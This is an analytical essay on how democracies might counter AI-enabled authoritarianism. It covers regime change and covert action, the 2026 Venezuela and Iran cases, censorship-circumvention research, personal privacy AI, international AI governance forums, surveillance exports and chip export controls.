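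Force can also start a civil war. More than 40% of countries have a civil war within ten years of an imposed regime change, according to Downes's essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, republished by Bunk. Intervention isn't necessarily the cause, because outsiders often target countries that are already unstable. But in *Catastrophic Success* (2023), a study of two centuries of cases, Downes concludes that regime change does make civil war more likely and doesn't make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely. He gives two main reasons. Defeated soldiers may scatter with their weapons and become insurgents, as many did in Iraq. A leader whom foreigners install also has to please both his patrons and his own people, who often want opposite things.

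The regimes that outsiders can overthrow most easily tend to be in poor, weak countries, which are the least likely to become democracies afterwards and are also unlikely to build advanced AI. China, the regime Amodei worries about most, is richer and more capable, but it has nuclear weapons, so nobody can safely invade it.

### Secret attempts

Amodei proposes having intelligence services weaken autocracies from within, a tactic with a long history. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used declassified records to identify 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Only 39% of the covert attempts, about 25, replaced the targeted leader. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) reviews her findings.

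Covert action by the United States was most likely to succeed against weak countries that were both democracies and US allies. It did badly against closed police states. Attempts to stir up resistance in Albania and Soviet Ukraine in the early Cold War both failed. This record gives little reason to expect covert action to work against a regime with excellent surveillance, although AI could also help attackers find weaknesses in the regime's computers.

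Even when the United States succeeded in changing a regime, it gained little. The new governments were no less likely than other countries to get into military disputes with it over the next decade, and no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations. Governments that survived an attempt became considerably more likely to clash with it. Targeted countries also suffered more civil wars and mass killings, especially when the attempt failed.

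When the United States covertly tried to change regimes, it often had aims other than democracy. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), an article on an antiwar website, quotes O'Rourke's finding that the United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of its 64 covert attempts. In at least six of these, it tried to replace a liberal democracy with a dictatorship. O'Rourke thinks American leaders acted mainly for security reasons. A coalition that wanted democracy might choose better allies, but its leaders would still be tempted to prefer a friendly dictator to an unpredictable election. Secrecy would also make it harder for voters to object.

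### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Eleven months later she was still in charge, and the country had no date for a presidential election, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). The movement Hugo Chávez founded still led the government, and Rodríguez's brother still presided over the National Assembly.

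So far, Venezuela has changed its leader but not its regime. Downes suggested as much within days, in comments that appear in Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026). The case also fits his research with Monten, in which they found that removing a leader but keeping his institutions was the approach least likely to bring democracy.

This could still change. The opposition leader María Corina Machado has returned, and the government is negotiating with part of the opposition. Under an American-backed plan, the country will renew its supreme court and electoral council, and then Rodríguez will declare the presidency vacant and start a six-month period for calling an election. 14ymedio's *Rubio sitúa las elecciones en Venezuela "idealmente" en 2027* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, wants a vote "ideally"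 in 2027 but would not guarantee one before President Trump leaves office. The United States has signed an oil agreement with the interim government, so it already has some of what it wanted without an election.

The war against Iran was far larger. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and on 8 March a council of clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him (dates from ABP Live, *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, 2026). Mojtaba has not appeared in public since. In November, Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* described six men making the main decisions together. Most come from the armed forces, including the Revolutionary Guards, the country's main military force.

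Iran is harder to classify than Venezuela. Power has moved from one cleric to a committee, which is a real change in how the regime works. But the same ruling group holds power under the same constitution, and nobody can vote it out, so this is closer to a change of leader than of regime.

American intelligence had expected something similar. Drezner's *Good Tactics Do Not Add Up to a Strategy on Iran* cites a Reuters report that the CIA thought hardliners from the Guards might replace Khamenei if he died, and argues that killing leaders works less well against a state with four decades of established institutions. In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, Vatanka (2026) thinks the more important result was that the Guards gained power.

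The war may also have helped the government at home. Weeks earlier, its forces had massacred protesters to stay in power. Hindustan Times reports that the war strengthened patriotic feeling and that unrest became a less immediate threat. The authorities have executed nearly 700 people this year and handed rifles to loyalists.

Iran's regime has survived the war, but that has not made it strong. Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* (2026) cites inflation of 89.8% and a forecast that the economy will shrink by 7.6% this year, and argues that the government is still losing legitimacy. If the regime falls in two years, people will argue about whether the bombing brought it down or prolonged its rule.

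### Why threatening to overthrow a nuclear power is dangerous

A threat to remove authoritarian governments could provoke a nuclear-armed one to attack first. Suppose such a government thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving the next decade if it does nothing, and a 30% chance if it attacks. It won't attack. But if a rival announces that it will remove every authoritarian government as soon as its AI is good enough, the government may come to believe that it has only a 20% chance of surviving by waiting. Attacking then becomes its rulers' best hope, although it would be a catastrophe for everyone else. Many dictators who lose power also face exile, prison or death, so they may accept risks that no sensible country would.

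The threat can do harm even if the target doesn't start a war. The target could steal its rival's AI, sabotage data centres or rush to deploy systems that its engineers don't trust. It might also let junior officers or machines launch weapons, in case an attack kills its leaders. Hindustan Times describes a version of this in Iran, where a decentralised chain of command is meant to allow missile launches to continue after senior commanders die. A nuclear power that did the same would be harder to disable by killing its leaders, but a false alarm would be more likely to start a war.

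The threat of attack would also make agreements on AI harder to reach. A treaty that limited AI would probably require inspectors to know where a country's largest data centres are and what they do. A government that expected an attack would see that information as a list of targets. It would also remember Libya, which agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Eight years later, NATO air power helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

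Cuba offers a mild example of how a government reacts to threats of force. President Trump said in November that he would "certainly consider" using force there before leaving office (O'Connor, *Can Cuba Survive Two More Years of Trump?*, 2026). The next day, Cuba's president said that repeated American threats had led his government to activate wartime structures in peacetime, and that it was holding weekly defence exercises, according to Glavred's *Куба готується до військового вторгнення США* (2026). China could do much more in response to such threats than Cuba, which has no nuclear weapons and can do little beyond these preparations.

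Threats sometimes produce concessions. Iran's leaders have hinted at reviving their nuclear programme, but in November they offered to let international inspectors return within two days of a deal. A government can accept a demand like that and stay in power. It has nothing to gain by agreeing to cease to exist, so even a threat that frightens it won't secure that agreement.

Even when a democracy condemns a dictatorship without promising to end it, the regime may take the criticism as a threat. In 1983, the year President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise named Able Archer was cover for a nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

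### Ties with democratic countries

Outsiders have had more success in countries that already had close ties with them. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Levitsky and Way followed 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections after the Cold War. They distinguish a government's vulnerability to Western pressure from the country's ties with the West, which include trade, migration, education, media and contacts between organisations. Most of the countries with close ties became democracies. Where ties were weak, pressure alone rarely led to democracy, and governments with a strong party and strong security forces usually survived.

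Slovakia shows how such ties can work. In 1997 the European Union left it out of the first round of membership talks, which included some of its neighbours, because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. Many Slovaks wanted to join, and in the next year's election a broad opposition alliance took power. Without any threat of invasion, the EU had given voters a reason to replace the government, and they could still do so through elections.

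China trades heavily with the West, but it has no elections that an opposition could win and no prospect of joining anything like the EU. Many of the countries in the study were also close to Western Europe or the United States and might have become democracies anyway. So ties to the West look most promising in countries where the opposition can still win elections.

AI may also make the biggest difference in those countries. Carrozza and colleagues argue that China built its system over decades on a base of neighbourhood committees and local police, but a government without that base can now buy much of the technology ready-made. Once a face recognition network is connected to a national identity database, it is hard to remove, even if the government that bought it loses power. If they are right, outsiders could do more good by keeping a half-free country from becoming a dictatorship than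 by trying to undo an established one. They also warn democracies not to assume that AI has made China's government all-powerful and so abandon the people who speak out there.

### What happened when students got past the censors

Governments and charities have long hoped that people would turn against authoritarian rule if they could read uncensored news. The best test of this hope is Chen and Yang's experiment, which showed that access alone changed little.

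Economists recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free software for getting past China's internet controls, and others nothing. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with the software to read foreign news, partly by making small payments for correct answers to questions about it. They then surveyed the students and, where they had permission, tracked which sites the students visited.

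Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Price and technical difficulty were therefore not the main obstacles for these students, who did not expect the news to be worth reading.

The encouraged students discovered that uncensored news was worth reading, and kept reading it. Some later paid for access themselves. As a group, they knew more about events that the censors had hidden, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. More of them also planned to leave the country.

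These changes lasted, probably because the students had acquired a habit of reading foreign news, whereas most of the effect of a single conversation with a persuasive AI fades. But the changes did not spread far. Roommates of the students who read foreign news learned a little from them, but too little to inform a whole campus unless many more students began reading. The students were also young and attended elite universities, and a critical student who emigrates may do less to change China than one who stays.

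The experiment suggests that outsiders should spend less on access alone and more on giving people a reason to use it. An AI assistant might be good at this, because someone who asks why her savings have lost value could get an honest answer without deciding to read about politics.

### Could a personal AI protect people from surveillance?

Amodei hopes for a personal AI that would defend people from surveillance and that governments would lose too much by suppressing. Such an AI could look for spyware on its owner's phone, warn her when a photograph reveals where she took it, rewrite her posts so that her style doesn't identify her, explain what the police may legally demand, and send messages through channels that are hard to trace. It could do nothing about street cameras, bank records or neighbours who inform on her.

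It needs a device that the government doesn't control. If the operating system secretly records the screen, an app can't keep what the user types private. Since September 2025, Russia has required phones sold there to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app. Governments can also pressure the companies that distribute software. In 2017, Apple removed many tools for bypassing censorship from its Chinese app store.

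An AI model also needs computing power. A modern phone can hold a model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which takes up about two gigabytes if each parameter uses four bits. But that model is much weaker than one the police would run in a data centre. The phone's owner could use a stronger model abroad, but only through an internet connection that the state can watch or cut. Iran shut down nearly all access for about a week during protests in November 2019. Satellite terminals can get round a shutdown, but they are expensive and police can search for them.

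Trust may be the hardest requirement. From 2018 to 2021, the FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service. More than 12,000 of its devices reached users who thought the service would hide their crimes from the police. A secret police force could offer dissidents a "protective" AI in the same way. Experts can inspect an open model's files and the app around it, but nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, and most people would have to rely on someone else's assessment.

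Even a perfect tool could identify its users. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 active opponents of the government, and 800 of them install the app.

| Share of everyone else who installs it | Total users | Share of users who are opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,800 | 44% |
| 1% | about 10,800 | 7% |
| 30% | about 300,000 | 0.3% |

A protective AI has to be something people want for ordinary reasons, such as homework and medical advice. If hardly anyone has the app, police can question everyone who does, but if a third of the city uses it, they have little reason to suspect someone for having it, and banning it would annoy a great many people.

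The best argument for Amodei's hope is that AI may become too useful for any government to ban. But a government can allow only licensed domestic assistants that help with homework and medicine, refuse political questions and report suspicious ones to the police. China already restricts what its chatbots may say. Most people might be content with a good approved assistant, much as most of the Beijing students were content with the censored internet.

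Open models make this kind of control harder. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Anyone could download and alter its files, and within weeks the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions about those subjects. A government can't recall files that people have already copied, but it can still punish people for having them, and a model that discusses Tiananmen doesn't protect its user from the police.

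There has been little work on such tools so far. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) argue that mainstream AI research pays too little attention to protecting privacy and to tools that help people resist surveillance. They also find little evidence on how widely existing safeguards are used. They think even small defensive improvements are worthwhile because authoritarian governments already have a large advantage.

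Social media's disappointing record is a reason for caution. In Egypt in 2011, protesters used Facebook to organise, and President Hosni Mubarak fell within three weeks even though he cut off the internet. The army took power again two years later. Elsewhere, governments learned to watch the platforms, flood them with propaganda and pressure the companies that ran them. An AI that runs on its owner's phone, by contrast, has no company in the middle to pressure. But in Dragu and Lupu's model, even a technology that helps only the opposition leads the government to repress more. A ruler could respond to private AI by searching phones at checkpoints.

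A foreign campaign to distribute the tool might also look like an attempt at overthrow, especially if its sponsors say they hope it will make regimes disintegrate. The sponsors would do better to present it as protection for private life and offer it everywhere, including in democracies, where people also have reasons to want it.

### Helping people when the regime stays

Patel's alternative is to share the benefits of AI even if the government never changes. He thinks the West was right to trade with China, because people there became better off and isolation, which hasn't ended one-party rule in North Korea, might not have ended it in China either. He would apply the same reasoning to AI, which could bring large gains in health and income.

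The World Bank estimates that close to 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty in four decades. Much of this was due to China's own reforms, such as letting farmers sell part of their crop, which led them to produce more. Foreign markets and investment also helped. A policy of keeping these people poor in the hope of a revolution would certainly have harmed them and might not have brought any benefit.

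Trade also made the Chinese state richer, and the state spent some of the money on police and surveillance. Amodei replies to Patel that powerful AI will make growth easy while political freedom remains hard, so policy should concentrate on freedom. He would give up some gains from trade to avoid strengthening authoritarian governments. His argument is weaker for people who are ill or poor now, and it depends on the growth reaching them even if their country is cut off from the AI industry.

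Some benefits are easy to separate from the means of repression. A cancer drug helps a patient in Shanghai and is useless to a censor, which is why Amodei would sell cures. A general AI model is much harder to separate, because the skills that let it read medical records also let it read private messages. One possible compromise is to sell its services from abroad, so that the provider could refuse surveillance work and close the accounts of police who attempt it. An authoritarian government may refuse to let its people depend on such a service, but then the government would be responsible for denying them the benefits.

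## Where are the rules for AI being made?

If outsiders can rarely replace an authoritarian government, they might at least agree with it on limits to its use of AI. In November 2021, the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. The members included China but not the United States. China still kept its surveillance cameras. Amodei wants an international taboo on large-scale AI surveillance, but the UNESCO recommendation shows that a taboo achieves little without enforcement.

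No binding AI agreement that includes China limits how a government may watch its own people. The table shows the main forums and texts as of December 2026.

| Forum or text | Who takes part | What binds, and who enforces it | Limits on state surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The 27 EU countries, and companies that sell there | Binding law; national regulators, the European Commission and courts | Bans or restricts some police uses, but leaves out national security |
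| Council of Europe convention on AI | European states, the EU, and others such as Japan and Canada | Binds countries that ratify it; they report to one another | General duties to protect rights, with an exemption for national security |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binds | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, led by China | A founding agreement on cooperation; no known penalties | None reported |
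| US-China AI dialogue | The two governments | Nothing binds | None |
| White House accord | The American president and six companies | Voluntary promises; outside auditors | None reported |

### Europe's bans and their exceptions

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since February 2025 it has banned some kinds of social scoring, predicting from someone's personality or profile alone that he will commit a crime, and using biometric data to infer people's race, religion or political opinions. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies.

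Police may use live facial recognition to identify people in public places only to look for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

The Act treats searching recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban it, so a police force that could not scan a protest as it happened could still search the recordings for people it suspected of an offence. In a democracy, the police might use this to look for someone who threw a petrol bomb, but in a country where joining an unauthorised protest is itself a crime, the same rule would allow the police to look for everyone who took part.

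The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that wanted to watch its critics could call them a security threat. European judges might not accept this. In 2020, in cases about phone and internet records, the EU's highest court ruled that a government can't escape EU law just by citing national security. The bans therefore depend on courts that can overrule the government, and a country that copied the Act without such courts would get much less protection from it.

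The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to take effect. Countries that join promise that their public authorities will use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can apply the same rules or take other measures. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law. Participating countries monitor one another through reports and meetings, and the convention has no court of its own.

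China has not joined the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. The convention may help protect people in countries that are drifting away from democracy, but it does nothing for those already living under the governments Amodei worries about most. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it.

### What the UN can do

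The UN's main attraction is that nearly every government has a say there, but this also keeps it from doing much about repression. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's capabilities and risks. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss those reports. The Dialogue's first meetings were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

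Neither body can make rules, and neither covers military AI. The panel could still matter to countries with few AI experts, which would otherwise have to rely on what companies or powerful governments tell them. But the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. Amodei's argument assumes that democracies want to write the rules, but the United States, the strongest democracy, is currently staying out of some of the places where other countries discuss them.

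### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. The two countries will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

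In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent in one country breaking into computers in the other. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the two countries may be able to agree on little more than modest steps like these, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

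Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said that the two sides would advance the dialogue there and that its aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control.

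Bessent was more specific the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is a much narrower promise. It might allow a drone to choose and kill one soldier by itself, which the broader promise would forbid.

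The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no text to settle which he meant. Xi and President Biden had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of their meeting.

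None of this addresses repression. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had said the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Both governments fear these things, and neither would have to change how it treats its own citizens to deal with them, which makes agreement easier. It also means the talks could succeed completely, and make an accidental war less likely, without easing repression in China.

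Trump's position on AI rules is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said he and Xi both want regulations. During the same visit, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

At home, Trump's administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. The reported promises cover how companies control their own systems and don't restrict what the American government, or any other, may do with those systems.

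### China's case for sovereignty and equal access

The Chinese government presents its position as a defence of weaker countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it argued that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding list of 13 proposals on subjects such as computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source models, technical standards and training. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body to promote cooperation.

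A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None belonged to the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. But Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, so not all the signatories are autocracies.

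By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). Russia's government has accepted it too. WAICO will help members exchange technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education projects, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Accounts of the agreement mention general aims, such as making AI safe and fair, but no inspectors or penalties, and no limits on how members police their own people.

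Many developing countries have good reasons to find China's offer attractive. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international efforts to govern AI outside the UN. It found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the developing world, took part in none. At the launch of WAICO, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The governments of those 118 countries would probably agree, whatever they think of the Chinese Communist Party.

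China also offers things that these countries can use. Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). In the same speech, he objected to stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, a complaint about American limits on technology exports. His audience could see the point without liking China, because in June 2026 an American government order had temporarily cut off users everywhere from Anthropic's best models. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta that relied on those models would have had no say in the decision.

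The promise not to interfere also appeals to governments in many former colonies, where people remember what happened when foreigners decided how they should live. Some of these countries have also seen powerful democracies overlook abuses by their allies. But sovereignty in this sense belongs to the government and not to the people it rules, so it protects dictators from outside scrutiny of their prisons as well as protecting poor democracies from bullying neighbours.

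China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Its view of sovereignty has a good deal of support there. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on Xinjiang. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, which later helped found WAICO, all voted no.

At home, China regulates facial recognition more than outsiders often think. Rules that took effect in June 2025 ban facial recognition cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms, and stop companies from requiring a face scan to prove identity when another method would work. But the rules allow the cameras in public places where public security requires them, and the police have a large say in when it does. Europe's rules also restrict companies more tightly than security services. The difference is that a European who thinks the police have broken the rules can go to an independent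 court or a newspaper.

A country can take China's courses and free models without adopting its censorship, so it would be a mistake to treat everything China proposes as a plan to export dictatorship. If democracies object to the whole package, they will struggle to persuade countries that mainly want the courses.

### How a technical standard gets made

Engineers also write rules for AI by setting standards for how a product should work or how to test it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets some of these standards. Its members are governments, but companies can also join and submit proposals to study groups, which discuss and redraft them. If a group agrees on a text with no policy implications, the ITU usually opens it to comments for four weeks and adopts it as a standard if nobody raises a serious objection. Texts that affect regulation go through a slower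 process in which governments have more say.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is not part of the UN. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, so China has one vote however many engineers it sends. Experts draft a standard over several rounds before the final vote. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If 40 countries vote, 11 votes against are enough to block it.

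Even so, sending many engineers helps. They write the first draft, and everyone else then argues about their wording. Delegates from other countries may not bother to object to a standard that doesn't affect their own companies, so a determined group can get many of its proposals adopted.

ITU and ISO standards are voluntary until a government or a buyer requires them. Some governments do, especially those without the staff to write their own. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard can affect who sells what in countries far from where it was approved.

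The best-known evidence of Chinese influence on surveillance standards comes from leaked documents, which the Financial Times covered in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* (2019). It reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Such standards can affect how police use surveillance. A standard for face databases that included a field for ethnicity, for example, would make it easier for any police force that bought a compliant system to search by ethnicity.

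But the leak is evidence only of what these companies proposed, not of whether the ITU adopted each proposal or whether anyone used it. In 2019, Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic rules that critics feared would give governments more control. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it.

A standards body's approval doesn't guarantee that a standard will be used, either. In the 1980s, ISO and a committee of the ITU approved a full set of rules for connecting computers, and the American government told its agencies to buy equipment that followed them. But most of the world used the rival rules that the internet now runs on, because those were free and already worked. The number of Chinese proposals, or even of approved standards with Chinese authors, is therefore a poor measure of how much surveillance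 results, and what governments buy is a better one.

### Who sells surveillance, and who buys it

When a city installs a camera network, the system comes with settings for how long it keeps footage, who can search it and what they can search for. If no law says otherwise, those settings are the rules people live under. A camera supplier can therefore influence daily life more than a treaty that the city's government signed but doesn't apply.

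Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected the best data on this trade. They started with 1,300 sources the Carnegie Endowment had gathered for a report on AI surveillance, and confirmed that 313 described a real deal. They then searched the websites of the companies involved, news reports, and a financial database of 2,878 facial recognition companies. This gave them 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

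China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 44% of China's deals but only 24% of America's. China did not sell other advanced technologies, such as robots, disproportionately to these governments, so its general trade patterns don't fully explain the difference.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest began, which suggests that the unrest prompted them to buy. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. The same economists found that local police in China also bought facial recognition after unrest in their area.

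The purchases tended to coincide with other signs of repression, such as bans on opposition parties and less fair media. That doesn't show that the cameras made repression worse, because a frightened ruler might order cameras and ban his opponents in the same month, and he could have banned them without the cameras. The data also count a contract for one building the same as one for a whole city, and they include sales to private companies as well as governments.

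China is one of many suppliers. The 52 autocracies and weak democracies in the sample made an average of 8.5 import deals each, including 2.2 with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. Most other sellers get much less attention. Germany came second in smart-city systems, which often include cameras, with 124 deals to China's 158. If China stopped selling, many of its customers could buy from another country, though perhaps at a higher price.

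The buyers are also a mixed group. Carrozza and colleagues mention Myanmar's military government and the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, and think these governments share a wish for more control over their populations, not an ideology. They also think ready-made systems help governments that are becoming authoritarian more than established autocracies such as China, which already had neighbourhood committees and local police to watch people.

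This is plausible, and the trade data fit it up to a point, since weak democracies are among the buyers and their institutions got worse around the time they bought. But Beraja and colleagues group weak democracies with autocracies in their main results, so we can't tell from those results which of the two gained more. Lian's argument that surveillance doesn't ensure enforcement also gives reason for doubt. A president who buys a camera network doesn't get the neighbourhood committees with it, or police who will reliably arrest whoever the cameras find. He may end up with an expensive system that his officials hardly use. The purchase is most worrying when he already has loyal police and mainly lacks information.

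Companies in democracies have also sold to established autocracies, including China. Amnesty International reported in *Out of Control* (2020) that the French company Morpho, now called Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition to Shanghai's police. The AI Act would not have prevented this, because it covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU and does not stop them from exporting what they can't sell at home. A separate EU law from 2021 requires a licence for some surveillance exports when a government warns the exporter that the buyer may use them for repression.

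Democratic governments can be more forceful with companies based in democracies. Sandvine, a Canadian company, made equipment for inspecting and blocking internet traffic. This technology is older than AI, but governments used it for similar ends. In February 2024, the United States restricted American exports to Sandvine, saying that Egypt's government had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship. By October the company had promised to leave dozens of countries that were not democracies, and the United States lifted the restrictions. This required no agreement with any authoritarian government, but Sandvine's former customers could still look for another supplier.

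## What could give democracies a stronger hand?

Sandvine gave in because it needed American technology. Chinese AI companies depend on foreign technology too, since the best AI chips come from American designers and Taiwanese factories that use Dutch and Japanese machines. Amodei wants democracies to withhold those chips, form a coalition, offer other countries conditional access to AI, and create a taboo against AI-enabled repression. These proposals put pressure on different governments, and some interfere with each other.

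### Withholding chips

Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them quickly, but a factory for advanced chips takes years to build. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told US senators that chips and chipmaking tools are the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

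The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes this partly to the belief that whoever first built human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. But the policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip that is now two generations behind the company's best. The conditions that followed in January included a cap at half the quantity shipped to American customers, outside testing and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

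Few of these chips arrived at first. More Chinese companies had licences by July, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's family in one quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). By then, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

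Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

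This limit is tight, but it isn't a complete ban. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same training would take about five months on 750 similar chips, though today's leading models need far more computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit covers one data centre or several that share their work. A company might therefore still rent smaller amounts of computing power in several unconnected places.

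The rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals.

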